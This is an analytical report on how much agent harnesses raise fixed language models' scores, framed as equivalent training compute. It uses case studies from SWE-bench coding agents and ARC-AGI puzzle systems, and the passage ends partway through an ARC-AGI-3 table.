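Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute adds *b* points to a score. A harness that adds *g* points then has a compute-equivalent gain of

10^(*g*/*b*).

If *b* is 10, a 7-point harness gain is worth 10^0.7, or about 5 times the training compute. If *b* is only 3, the same 7 points are worth 10^(7/3), or about 215 times.

| Points added by tenfold compute | Compute-equivalent gain of a 7-point improvement |
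|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 215 |
| 1 | 10,000,000 |

The harness adds the same number of solved tasks in every row. The compute-equivalent gain grows because extra training raises the score less in each successive row, so a very high gain may mean only that training is a poor way to improve on that benchmark. Small errors in *b* also matter more when the curve is flat. If the true value is 2 or 4 instead of 3, the gain of 215 becomes about 3,200 or 56.

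Davidson and colleagues had this problem with real data. On a test of answering questions from several documents, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with roughly ten times the training compute, so the formula gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this estimate very uncertain, and its slope is based on only two models. Their line-fitting method also valued Minerva's fine-tuning, combined with a majority vote over many answers, at 12 times the training compute on one science and technology benchmark and 1,200,000 times on a harder maths benchmark. They judged some of these values implausibly high. In the repeat analysis of chain of thought, the eighth benchmark gave a gain of 0.05, because the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one, which made the curve slope downwards.

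An S-shaped curve only partly solves this. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted such curves, which level off at both ends as benchmark scores do. It estimated that training models such as OpenAI's o1 to reason at length was equivalent to roughly 10 times more training compute, with large uncertainty. But an S-shaped curve is still flat near its ends, where a few points again translate into a huge factor. According to the article, a very large gain can describe a training run that could not happen, because there isn't enough text to carry it out. Part of the estimated gain also comes from inference spending, because the reasoning models wrote much longer answers.

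### Carrying the figure to another task or model

More training compute improves a model at most tasks, while an enhancement may help with only one. Toolformer improved answers to factual questions as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would, but it did not improve translation, even though it had a translation tool. So a harness with a compute-equivalent gain of 215 on one benchmark does not make a model equivalent overall to one trained with 215 times the compute.

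*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggested that regulators could state a safety margin in equivalent training compute, and argued that enhancements are unlikely to lift a model past several generations of larger ones. InstructGPT's gain of over 3,900-fold was measured on what its developers were training it to do, so it doesn't refute that argument. But it does show that a margin based on an average gain could be far too small for the specific task a regulator is worried about.

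An enhancement may also help small models catch up without improving the best one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this among the things that a single measure of "effective compute" hides. Orca, a small model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, is an example. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain at about 10, but noted that the method cannot improve the largest models because it needs a stronger model as the teacher.

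Even on one task, the gain in equivalent training compute can vary with the size of the model, and when it does, the two ways of defining it give different answers. Davidson and colleagues define it as how much more compute the plain model would need to catch up, while Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* defines it as how much compute the improvement saves at equal performance. Suppose a harness adds 7 points to a model's score, and tenfold compute adds 10 points without the harness but 14 with it. The plain model would need 10^(7/10), or about 5, times as much compute to catch up. A model with the harness could match the plain model's original score with compute reduced by a factor of only 10^(7/14), or about 3.2.

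There is good evidence of such effects in pre-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The paper says harnesses might show similar effects but does not test this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, also says that progress may steepen the curve instead of shifting it, but leaves measuring this to later work.

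### Why gains do not simply multiply

If tenfold compute adds 10 points and two parts of a harness each add 7, each part has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Multiplying the two gains gives 25, which is correct only if the parts add 14 points together, as they do when they fix different failures. If both fix the same 7 tasks out of 100, they add only 7 points together, and their combined gain is 5.

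Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns of this kind, partly because multiplying many gains soon gives absurdly large numbers, but they had too little data to check. Gundlach and colleagues later measured the effect for training methods. They looked at the improvements that lead from an LSTM to a modern Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted total of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times. For four of the newer improvements alone, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times.

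They suggest that the parts of a working system work better together. Removing one part loses its own benefit and also makes the others less effective, so testing the parts one at a time counts some of the same loss more than once. The overlapping losses in SWE-agent's ablation are consistent with this explanation.

Components can also make each other more effective. *Asclepius* (2026) added a self-revising harness, skill files and helper agents to a clinical agent. Alone, these raised its overall rating by 0.18, 0.12 and 0.04 respectively. On two measures, taking critical actions and acting in time, all three together scored at least 0.10 higher than any one alone. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), two components each lowered a question-answering agent's score when added alone, but adding both gave 0.271, compared with about 0.145 predicted from the effects of pairs. The paper treats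 this result as exploratory because its margin of error almost reaches zero and the effect nearly vanished on a set of maths problems.

The benefit of adding a part also varies with the task. In the Minerva estimates, adding the majority vote multiplied the compute-equivalent gain by 1.2 on an easier maths benchmark and by about 700 on the harder one, although the flat curve must account for much of that difference. Researchers have to test a combined harness as a whole to know how large its gain is.

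### One-off gains and yearly rates

A compute-equivalent gain of 5 is a single improvement, whereas a rate of 5 times a year would compound to 125 times after three years. Davidson and colleagues thought some methods, including majority voting and submitting the highest-rated answer, might be one-time gains because there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. They saw more room for improvement in tools, prompting and agent designs. Forecasters, including the AI-risk organisation SaferAI, have since used the unit to project future gains, which requires assuming how often new improvements arrive.

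The published yearly rates mostly measure how fast the compute needed to train a *new* model to a given ability falls. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate. A one-off fivefold gain equals about eight months of progress at a factor of 10 a year, more than two years at 2, and about five months at 50. None of these rates applies to a frozen model. According to Epoch AI, much of the improvement comes from better training data, which does nothing for a model whose training is over.

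The choice of baseline can also create a trend where there is none. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 times when measured against ordinary Transformers. Harnesses could produce a similar illusion. If a harness helps strong models more than weak ones, its measured benefit will rise with each new model release even if the harness never changes. Measuring a yearly rate for harnesses therefore requires keeping the model, tasks and budget fixed and varying only the date of the harness.

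## Coding agents: GPT-4-class models under successive harnesses

In 2024, dozens of teams together ran something close to that experiment. They built harnesses around the same few models and publicly posted their scores on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Nobody controlled the budgets, and some teams changed the model along with the harness. But the published figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, are detailed enough to separate the effect of new harnesses from most other changes.

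### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer who resolves an issue submits the changed code, often with new tests. The researchers collected about 90,000 such submissions and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass.

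An agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code. The average project has 438,000 lines and the average human fix changed 33, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. A script then runs tests that the agent has never seen. Tests that failed before the human fix check whether the agent has resolved the issue, and tests that passed both before and after it check whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent must pass every test to solve the task.

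Most teams report scores on a subset of SWE-bench. Lite has 300 self-contained tasks, mainly bug fixes, which the benchmark's makers selected to make testing cheaper. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed a review by 93 programmers. The reviewers flagged 38% of the tasks they examined as too vague and 61% as having tests that might reject a correct solution. One task, for example, required a warning whose exact wording the issue didn't include.

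Scores on different SWE-bench sets are not comparable. With GPT-4 Turbo, the SWE-agent harness solved 12.5% of the full set, 18.0% of Lite and 22.4% of Verified.

### The published scores

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compiled many of the scores in this table. The others come from OpenAI and the harnesses' developers. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually identified by a date.

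| Reported | Model and snapshot | Harness | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | Retrieval | 2.7% | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | Plain shell | 11.0% | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | SWE-agent | 18.0% | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 (no snapshot listed) | AutoCodeRover | 19.0% | – |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | CodeR | 28.3% | – |
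| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Aider, one attempt | 20.3% | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Aider, repeated attempts | 25.0% | – |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o (gpt-4o-2024-05-13) | Agentless, first version | 27.3% | – |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o (gpt-4o-2024-05-13) | Agentless, run by OpenAI | – | 33.2% |
| Late 2024 | GPT-4o (gpt-4o-2024-05-13) | SWE-agent | 18.3% | 23.2% |
| Late 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless, revised version | 32.0% | 38.8% |
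| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 23.0% | 33.6% |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands | 26.7% | – |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Composio SWEkit | – | 40.6% |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | "Tools" | – | 49.0% |

### One model from 2.7% to 28.3%

OpenAI observed in August 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval harness to 28.3% with CodeR. Both scores appear to come from the same weights. *SWE-agent* reports the 2.7% for gpt-4-1106-preview, and *CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used that snapshot too. The label "GPT-4" is ambiguous because Jimenez and colleagues also list an older snapshot, gpt-4-32k-0613, among the models they tested, although their main results table has a row for GPT-4 Turbo.

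The retrieval harness matched words in the issue against words in the code, pasted the best-matching files into the prompt and had the model write the whole fix at once. In almost half of the tasks, the 27,000 tokens of code that fit in the prompt included none of the files that needed editing. The model could not run code or correct mistakes, and only 30% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers on Lite were in a format that the patching program could apply. Finding the right code was only part of the difficulty, since GPT-4 still solved only 3.4% of tasks when Jimenez and colleagues supplied just the lines around the true fix.

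Giving the model a plain shell raised the score to 11.0%, and SWE-agent's purpose-built interface raised it to 18.0%.

CodeR then split the job among five roles, each with its own tools:

1. A manager reads the issue and picks a plan from a short list.
2. A reproducer writes a test that triggers the bug.
3. A fault localizer runs this test and the project's existing ones, and records which lines of code each test executes. Lines that run mostly in failing tests are the likeliest culprits. It combines this ranking with a word search of the kind the retrieval harness used.
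4. An editor changes the code, using search commands from AutoCodeRover, which look up classes and methods by name, and the editing commands from SWE-agent.
5. A verifier runs the tests again.

The plan specifies which role acts after a success or failure, and ordinary code enforces it, so the model doesn't have to remember a long plan or decide what kind of step to take next. Chen and colleagues call these plans experience provided by human experts and consider them one of the key factors in the result. Part of CodeR's gain therefore comes from knowledge of how programmers fix bugs, which its developers wrote into the software. But that knowledge applies to bugs in general, and a single release makes it available for any Python project.

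To see which parts of the harness mattered, Chen and colleagues ran reduced versions on 50 of the tasks. The full harness solved 11, the version without fault localization 7, and the version without the roles and plans 5. Both parts seem to have helped, but these numbers are too small to rank them.

CodeR's bigger budget explains little of its lead over SWE-agent. CodeR could spend up to $8 per task and SWE-agent up to $4, but on average CodeR used only 22% more tokens per task (299,000 versus 245,000).

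The full range of almost 26 points overstates the scaffolding overhang, which is measured from the best harness available when the model came out. The plain shell agent's 11.0% is a fairer starting point than retrieval's 2.7%, because the agent adapted an existing framework for interactive coding. Outsiders raised the score by about 17 points from there within roughly seven months of the snapshot's date in November 2023.

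### GPT-4o and the choice among candidate fixes

In SWE-agent, GPT-4o scored 18.3% on SWE-bench Lite, almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 18.0%. GPT-4o scored higher in two harnesses that gave it less freedom.

Aider (2024) is a coding assistant that normally works alongside a programmer. It gives the model a compact map of a project's files, classes and functions, which the model uses to choose what to read. After each edit, Aider checks the code for errors, runs the project's existing tests and returns any failures to the model. GPT-4o solved 20.3% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt per task, and 25.0% when a script restarted the task from scratch if the result contained an error or failed an existing test.

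Agentless removes the loop in which the model chooses its next action. It has the model narrow the search from the whole project to a few files, then to classes and functions, and finally to the lines to edit. At the second stage, Agentless gives the model only the headings of classes and functions, because providing full files cost more and gave less accurate results. The model then writes about 40 candidate fixes, and Agentless chooses one to submit.

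In the revised version of their paper, Xia and colleagues compared ways of choosing among the model's candidate fixes. Taking the most common fix solved 25.7% of Lite, and discarding fixes that broke existing tests raised this to 27.0%. The largest gain came from having the model write new tests that reproduce the bug and keeping the fixes that passed them, which raised the score to 32.0% for about $0.25 more per task. At least one candidate was correct in 42.0% of tasks, so a perfect verifier would have added another 10 points with the same model and candidates. MentatBot, a closed-source harness that also generates tests, reached 38.0% on Lite with GPT-4o.

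The first version of Agentless made about 40 attempts at each fix but used only about 42,000 tokens per task, far fewer than SWE-agent used with GPT-4 Turbo. Its gain over SWE-agent therefore does not seem to come from using more tokens. Many short calls can use fewer tokens than one long session in which the prompt keeps growing.

On Lite, changing the harness raised the score more than switching to a newer model did. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, raised SWE-agent's score by 5 points, while keeping GPT-4 Turbo and replacing SWE-agent with CodeR raised the score by 10. The comparison is slightly biased against Claude, because SWE-agent's developers had designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo. Over a longer period, newer models brought much larger gains than new harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 in a minimal harness later solved about twice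 as much of Verified as GPT-4o did in the revised Agentless.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained less from the open harnesses. OpenHands, first released as OpenDevin, is an open-source alternative to Devin, a commercial agent that plans a job and carries it out with a file editor, a terminal and a search engine. OpenHands beat SWE-agent by 3.7 points (11 tasks) on Lite, and Composio SWEkit beat SWE-agent by 7 points on Verified. Neither comparison specifies which snapshot of the model was used, so these gains are less certain than those for the two OpenAI models.

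### Gains that came from something else

Two of the most quoted gains for GPT-4o end at the same score, 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but have different causes. OpenAI reported that the model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, using the best open harness each time. The score rose because Verified left out impossible tasks, which raised the score within each band of difficulty, and had a larger share of easy tasks. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) compared 23% in SWE-agent with 33.2% in Agentless, both on Verified, so that 10-point rise came from the change of harness. GPT-4o later scored 38.8% on Verified with a revised Agentless. That gain over the first version is similar to the gain of about 5 points on Lite.

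The highest score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the table, 49.0%, comes from a retrained model that Anthropic released under the same name in October 2024. Its lead over SWEkit therefore reflects both new weights and a new harness. Similarly, OpenDevin scored 16.7% on Lite with GPT-4 and later, as OpenHands, 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of that gain came from the better model rather than the harness.

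Aider topped the Lite leaderboard in May 2024 with a score of 26.3%, using a script that alternated between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for up to six attempts. With GPT-4o alone, it scored 25.0%.

Differences in the rules have also distorted comparisons. Aider corrected its published chart after finding that one AutoCodeRover score was measured with three submissions allowed per task, and one OpenDevin score with hints supplied with the benchmark. The computer setup used for grading can also affect scores. When Chen and colleagues regraded other teams' published fixes on their own system, an Amazon agent's score fell from 20.3% to 17.0%.

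### Tuning, faulty tests and memorized fixes

Harness developers could see the public tasks and their solutions, so they may have tuned their designs to the benchmark. The SWE-agent team guarded against this by choosing its settings on a separate development set. SWE-agent scored 12.5% on the full test set, compared with 1.3% for retrieval, so this is good evidence that a harness can help with bugs its designers did not study.

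CodeR provides weaker evidence. Its developers chose how to weight the two fault-finding methods after trying values on ten issues, apparently from Lite itself. The weighting hardly mattered, since almost any mixture worked equally well, but readers cannot tell how often the developers revised the roles and prompts after seeing results. Most other entries are even harder to check. Martinez and Franch (2025) examined 178 entries on the Lite and Verified leaderboards in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* and noted that submitters do not have to disclose how they obtained their scores.

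Some researchers have automated the tuning. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed while a coding agent rewrote the code of its own harness. The system tested the new versions on SWE-bench tasks and favoured the better ones when choosing which to modify next. The search for a better harness then depends much less on human programmers. But because the benchmark score helped to select the harness, the winner's score on those tasks probably overstates how well it would do on other tasks. The self-written harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 had the same weakness.

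Faulty grading is easier to check, because other researchers can regrade published fixes. *UTBoost* (2025) did so with stronger tests. Xia and colleagues removed 51 tasks whose descriptions gave away the exact fix, pointed to a wrong one or left out necessary information. The table shows the effect on CodeR's lead over SWE-agent when both used GPT-4 Turbo.

| Grading on Lite | SWE-agent | CodeR | CodeR's lead in points |
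|---|---|---|---|
| Official score | 18.0% | 28.3% | 10.3 |
| Regraded on CodeR's system | 16.7% | 27.3% | 10.7 |
| Regraded with stronger tests | 17.3% | 26.7% | 9.3 |
| Without the 51 unsuitable tasks | 16.9% | 28.5% | 11.6 |

The lead stays between 9 and 12 points, so weak tests and bad descriptions cannot explain it. But all four rows use the same published fixes, and none shows how much CodeR's score would vary between runs.

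Verified also turned out to have serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those tasks make up 16% of Verified, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated from a smaller review.

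OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce human-written fixes or exact details of some tasks, which they must have seen in training. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the name of a setting that the hidden tests required but the issue did not clearly ask for. A new model can therefore beat an old one on Verified partly because its training data included more of the answers.

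This problem is much less damaging to a comparison between two harnesses around a frozen model, since the model has memorized the same fixes in both. A better harness could still help the model turn a half-remembered fix into working code, and that gain would disappear on a new bug. There is little sign of this in the 2024 results. The SWE-agent paper found no correlation between an issue's age and the agent's chance of solving it, although older fixes have had more time to spread through training data. This evidence is indirect, and OpenAI's direct tests covered much newer models.

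The gains for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o therefore hold up fairly well, but for a narrow kind of work. Experienced engineers could finish about 90% of the tasks in Verified within an hour, according to Brand and Denain, and almost half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. Agentless and CodeR both depend on the extensive tests that come with all the projects, so a company whose code has few tests would probably gain less from either harness. Xia and colleagues also found that agents with search tools did better than Agentless when an issue gave no clue where the bug was, so a different mix of tasks could change which harness does best.

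### Why plain loops caught up

SWE-bench's maintainers now also run models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop that gives the model a shell and no special tools. They say on the benchmark's website that they use it to compare the models themselves and do not tune the loop for higher scores.

The advantage of more elaborate harnesses over this loop has shrunk. Brand and Denain cite a score of 70.2% on Verified for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a custom harness, 17 points above its score in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent. In February 2026, the highest score OpenAI cited for any system was 80.9%, so a more elaborate harness could have added about 4 points at most.

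One likely reason is that newer models do for themselves what harnesses once had to arrange. A model that writes a test to reproduce a bug unprompted needs CodeR's reproducer less, and one that handles a shell well needs SWE-agent's editor less. This fits Fan and colleagues' results for ready-made file tools. Developers' training choices may also contribute. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call SWE-agent's tools correctly, and they attribute such problems to developers optimizing their models for particular harnesses. As a result, an elaborate harness with unfamiliar commands can do worse than a shell. Martinez and Franch found that no single design consistently led the leaderboards, where entries ranged from fixed procedures like Agentless to groups of agents.

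The benchmark's limits may account for much of the narrowing, though, because a harness cannot add many points when few solvable tasks remain. Across all 500 tasks, the better harness multiplied the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks by 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by no more than 1.3 for Opus 4.5. If the 82 flawed tasks are impossible and are excluded, those factors become 3.1 and up to 2.7, and most of the apparent decline disappears. The true effect probably lies between the two calculations, because models do solve some of the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, in at least one case using details memorized in training.

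## Abstract puzzles: the ARC-AGI record

The puzzles in ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, come with a way to check a proposed solution. A coding agent, by contrast, often has to write its own tests because the ones that decide its score are hidden. Outsiders have repeatedly used ARC-AGI's built-in check to push an existing model to the top of the leaderboard. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tests leading entries on unpublished puzzles and usually reports the cost. Its records show fairly clearly how much each harness added and how soon a newer model caught up.

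### What a puzzle asks

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might extend each line until it meets a wall, or recolour the largest shape. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the whole output grid. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), every puzzle follows a different rule and requires only ideas that small children have, such as objects and simple counting. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

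A model can write its guess at the rule as a short program. The harness then runs the program on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs. This check needs no further call to the model and so little computing that the harness can reject thousands of wrong programs. Repeated sampling works best when wrong answers are this easy to reject.

The check can still pass a wrong program, because several rules may fit the same examples. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle in which water flows downwards in every example, but the test grid adds walls that block it. Most of the answers Land's system generated ignored the walls.

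The original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public evaluation puzzles and 100 "semi-private" ones, which ARC Prize shows to commercial models but does not publish. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second.

### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

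In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a harness that turned each puzzle into a programming problem for GPT-4o:

1. The harness shows GPT-4o the example pairs and asks for a Python program that turns each input into its output. It repeats this thousands of times.
2. It runs every program on the examples.
3. It picks the most promising of the failed programs and has GPT-4o debug them.
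4. It selects the programs that did best on the examples and submits their outputs for the test grid.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 43% on the semi-private set with 2,048 programs per puzzle, and Chollet and colleagues list 42% on the public set. When GPT-4o answered directly, it scored 5% on the semi-private set and 9% on the public one. The direct runs had one attempt per puzzle instead of two, which slightly exaggerates the gap, but a second attempt would not account for the 38-point difference on the semi-private set.

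Greenblatt's own headline figure was higher than the verified scores, which are safer to use. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) cites his post as *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, where SoTA means "state of the art". ARC Prize reproduced a chart of his results that counts the best three answers to each puzzle, so looser scoring may explain part of the difference.

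The leaderboard's rules limited an entry to $10,000 of model use, or $20 per puzzle if that had to cover all 500 puzzles in the two sets. Spending more would have raised the score only slowly, because Greenblatt found that accuracy rose by about the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs. Chollet and colleagues estimate that reaching 85% would take about 100 million programs per puzzle and cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. That implies a gain of about 2.7 points per doubling, so each further 2.7 points requires as many new programs as the whole search up to then.

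Some of the 43% may also be due more to the search than to GPT-4o. Entrants in a 2020 contest mostly used brute-force search through programs built from hand-written operations, without a language model. Together, their entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, although the best single solver of this kind reached only 40%. GPT-4o made the hand-written operations unnecessary because it could propose plausible rules in ordinary Python.

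Later in 2024, the entrepreneur Jeremy Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write many programs and improve the best of them over several generations. ARC Prize reported that his harness scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for the model alone. Other teams reached similar scores by fine-tuning a small model on each puzzle's examples, but that changes the model's weights, so it isn't scaffolding overhang.

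### Four systems on ARC-AGI-2

Many rules in ARC-AGI-2 are awkward to write as code, so Berman switched from Python to English for his next system. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, he explains that xAI's model Grok 4 first writes 30 sets of instructions for solving a puzzle. Further calls to Grok 4 apply each set to the example grids, and the harness scores the results. If no set gets every example right, Grok 4 revises each of the best five based on their errors. If that fails too, it writes five new sets that combine the strengths of the best five.

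Each check now requires calls to a model, which can misapply a correct rule, so checking is more expensive and less reliable than running a program. The system still scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Grok 4 alone scored about 16% at $2 to $4 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. On ARC-AGI-1, the harness raised the score from about 68% at $1 per puzzle to 79.6% at $8.42. Kellogg (2025) wrote that the system combined models from five companies, which would invalidate the comparison with Grok 4 alone, but Berman's account names only Grok 4.

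A rival system by Eric Pang kept Python and built a library of useful program parts as it worked. It scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-1 it came within 3 points of Berman's score and cost $2.56 per puzzle, less than a third of what his system cost.

In November 2025 a start-up called Poetiq announced a harness for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model proposes a solution, criticises it, refines it and checks it in a loop. This needs no retraining, according to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3*. ARC Prize (2025) verified that the harness raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $30.57.

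Extra spending alone does not account for that gain. Google sells a mode called Deep Think, which spends more on each problem by reasoning at much greater length. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, so Poetiq's harness scored higher at two-fifths of the price. Poetiq also reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle, and later 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The 75% figure, which The Decoder covered, did not come from the official semi-private test.

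Johan Land, an independent researcher, then combined three companies' models. His system collects up to 29 answers per puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models read the puzzle as text for 8 of the answers, look at a picture of it for 10 and write code for 11. Three more calls to GPT-5.2 each read all the reasoning side by side and pick two answers. The system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, a result ARC Prize announced on 3 February 2026. GPT-5.2, which supplied 21 of the 29 answers, scored 52.9% on its own at $1.90 per puzzle.

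Land also published an analysis of a run on the public puzzles. At least one of the collected answers was right for 144 of the 167 test grids, and the system solved 128. By his figures, submitting the two most common answers would have solved 120. The judges added only eight, so most of the gain probably came from many varied attempts. The judges helped when the majority was wrong. On one puzzle, 20 answers fell into two wrong groups, and the judges picked the only right one.

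Land adjusted his design on the public puzzles, where it scored 76.1%. It scored only 3 points lower on puzzles he had never seen, so he did not overfit by much. The method may cost less to run than the official figure. His public run cost $19.69 per puzzle, and he attributes the higher official cost mainly to failed calls to OpenAI's servers.

The table compares the systems described so far, except Pang's, with their models. Amounts in brackets are costs per puzzle. The last column gives the factor by which the harness multiplied the odds of solving a puzzle.

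| System | Model | Benchmark | Model alone | With harness | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, June 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43% | 14 times |
| Berman, December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ARC-AGI-1 | 14% | 53.6% | 7 times |
| Berman, September 2025 | Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16% ($2–4) | 29.4% | 2.2 times |
| Poetiq, November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% ($0.81) | 54% ($30.57) | 2.6 times |
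| Land, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 and two others | ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% ($1.90, GPT-5.2) | 72.9% ($38.99) | 2.4 times |

The two gains from 2024 are much larger than the rest. One likely reason is that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered almost at once, while developers trained the later models to reason at length first. A model that tries and rejects several rules as it reasons already does some of what Greenblatt's harness did. But the benchmarks also differ, and the first gain is very imprecise as a multiple because the starting score was only five puzzles in 100.

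### How long each lead lasted

For about six months, no model used alone matched Greenblatt's score. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 18% in September 2024. That December, a preview of its successor, o3, scored 75.7% at about $200 per puzzle. It also beat Berman's first record, set two weeks earlier.

Berman's second record lasted two months, until Gemini 3 Pro passed it with 31% on 18 November 2025. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) noted that both Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think had overtaken Berman's and Pang's systems. Poetiq announced its result two days later. GPT-5.2 came out the following month, and its Pro version matched Poetiq's score at half the cost, with 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle.

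Land's lead was the shortest. Nine days after ARC Prize announced his result, Google presented a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6%, a figure IntuitionLabs also lists. Land's lead was about eight weeks if counted from 15 December, when he submitted his system, and verification took up much of that time.

Comparing announcement dates also makes harnesses and models look more separate than they are. Deep Think runs a long search of its own. ARC Prize found that on one easy puzzle, Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Pro used 96. Outside harnesses add search too, so a developer can overtake one partly by building more search into its own product.

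Developers may also have trained their models on this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize noticed Deep Think using the benchmark's standard code numbers for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt never mentioned them. New models may therefore catch up with harnesses faster on ARC-AGI than on tasks that developers don't train them for.

Harnesses can also regain the lead by moving to the newer model. IntuitionLabs lists two later systems at 95.1% and 97.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but doesn't say which set of puzzles was used. Land expects his design to score higher with stronger models but to improve their scores by less. For someone who has only the older model, the harness is just as useful after a better model appears. Gemini 3 Pro still scores 23 points higher with Poetiq's loop than without it.

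### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the single puzzles with games. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions or stated goal. For each level the agent completes, the scoring divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the agent used, and squares the result. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1% for that level. Later levels count for more.

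This removes the quick check that Greenblatt's method relied on. The agent has no solved examples to test a rule against, and each action it takes to try a rule in the game counts against it. It has to learn from what it has already seen, so its performance depends heavily on what the harness keeps in the prompt.

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. Both scores are for the same 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The costs per game below are the published totals divided by 55.

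| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($475) | 98.6% ($315) |
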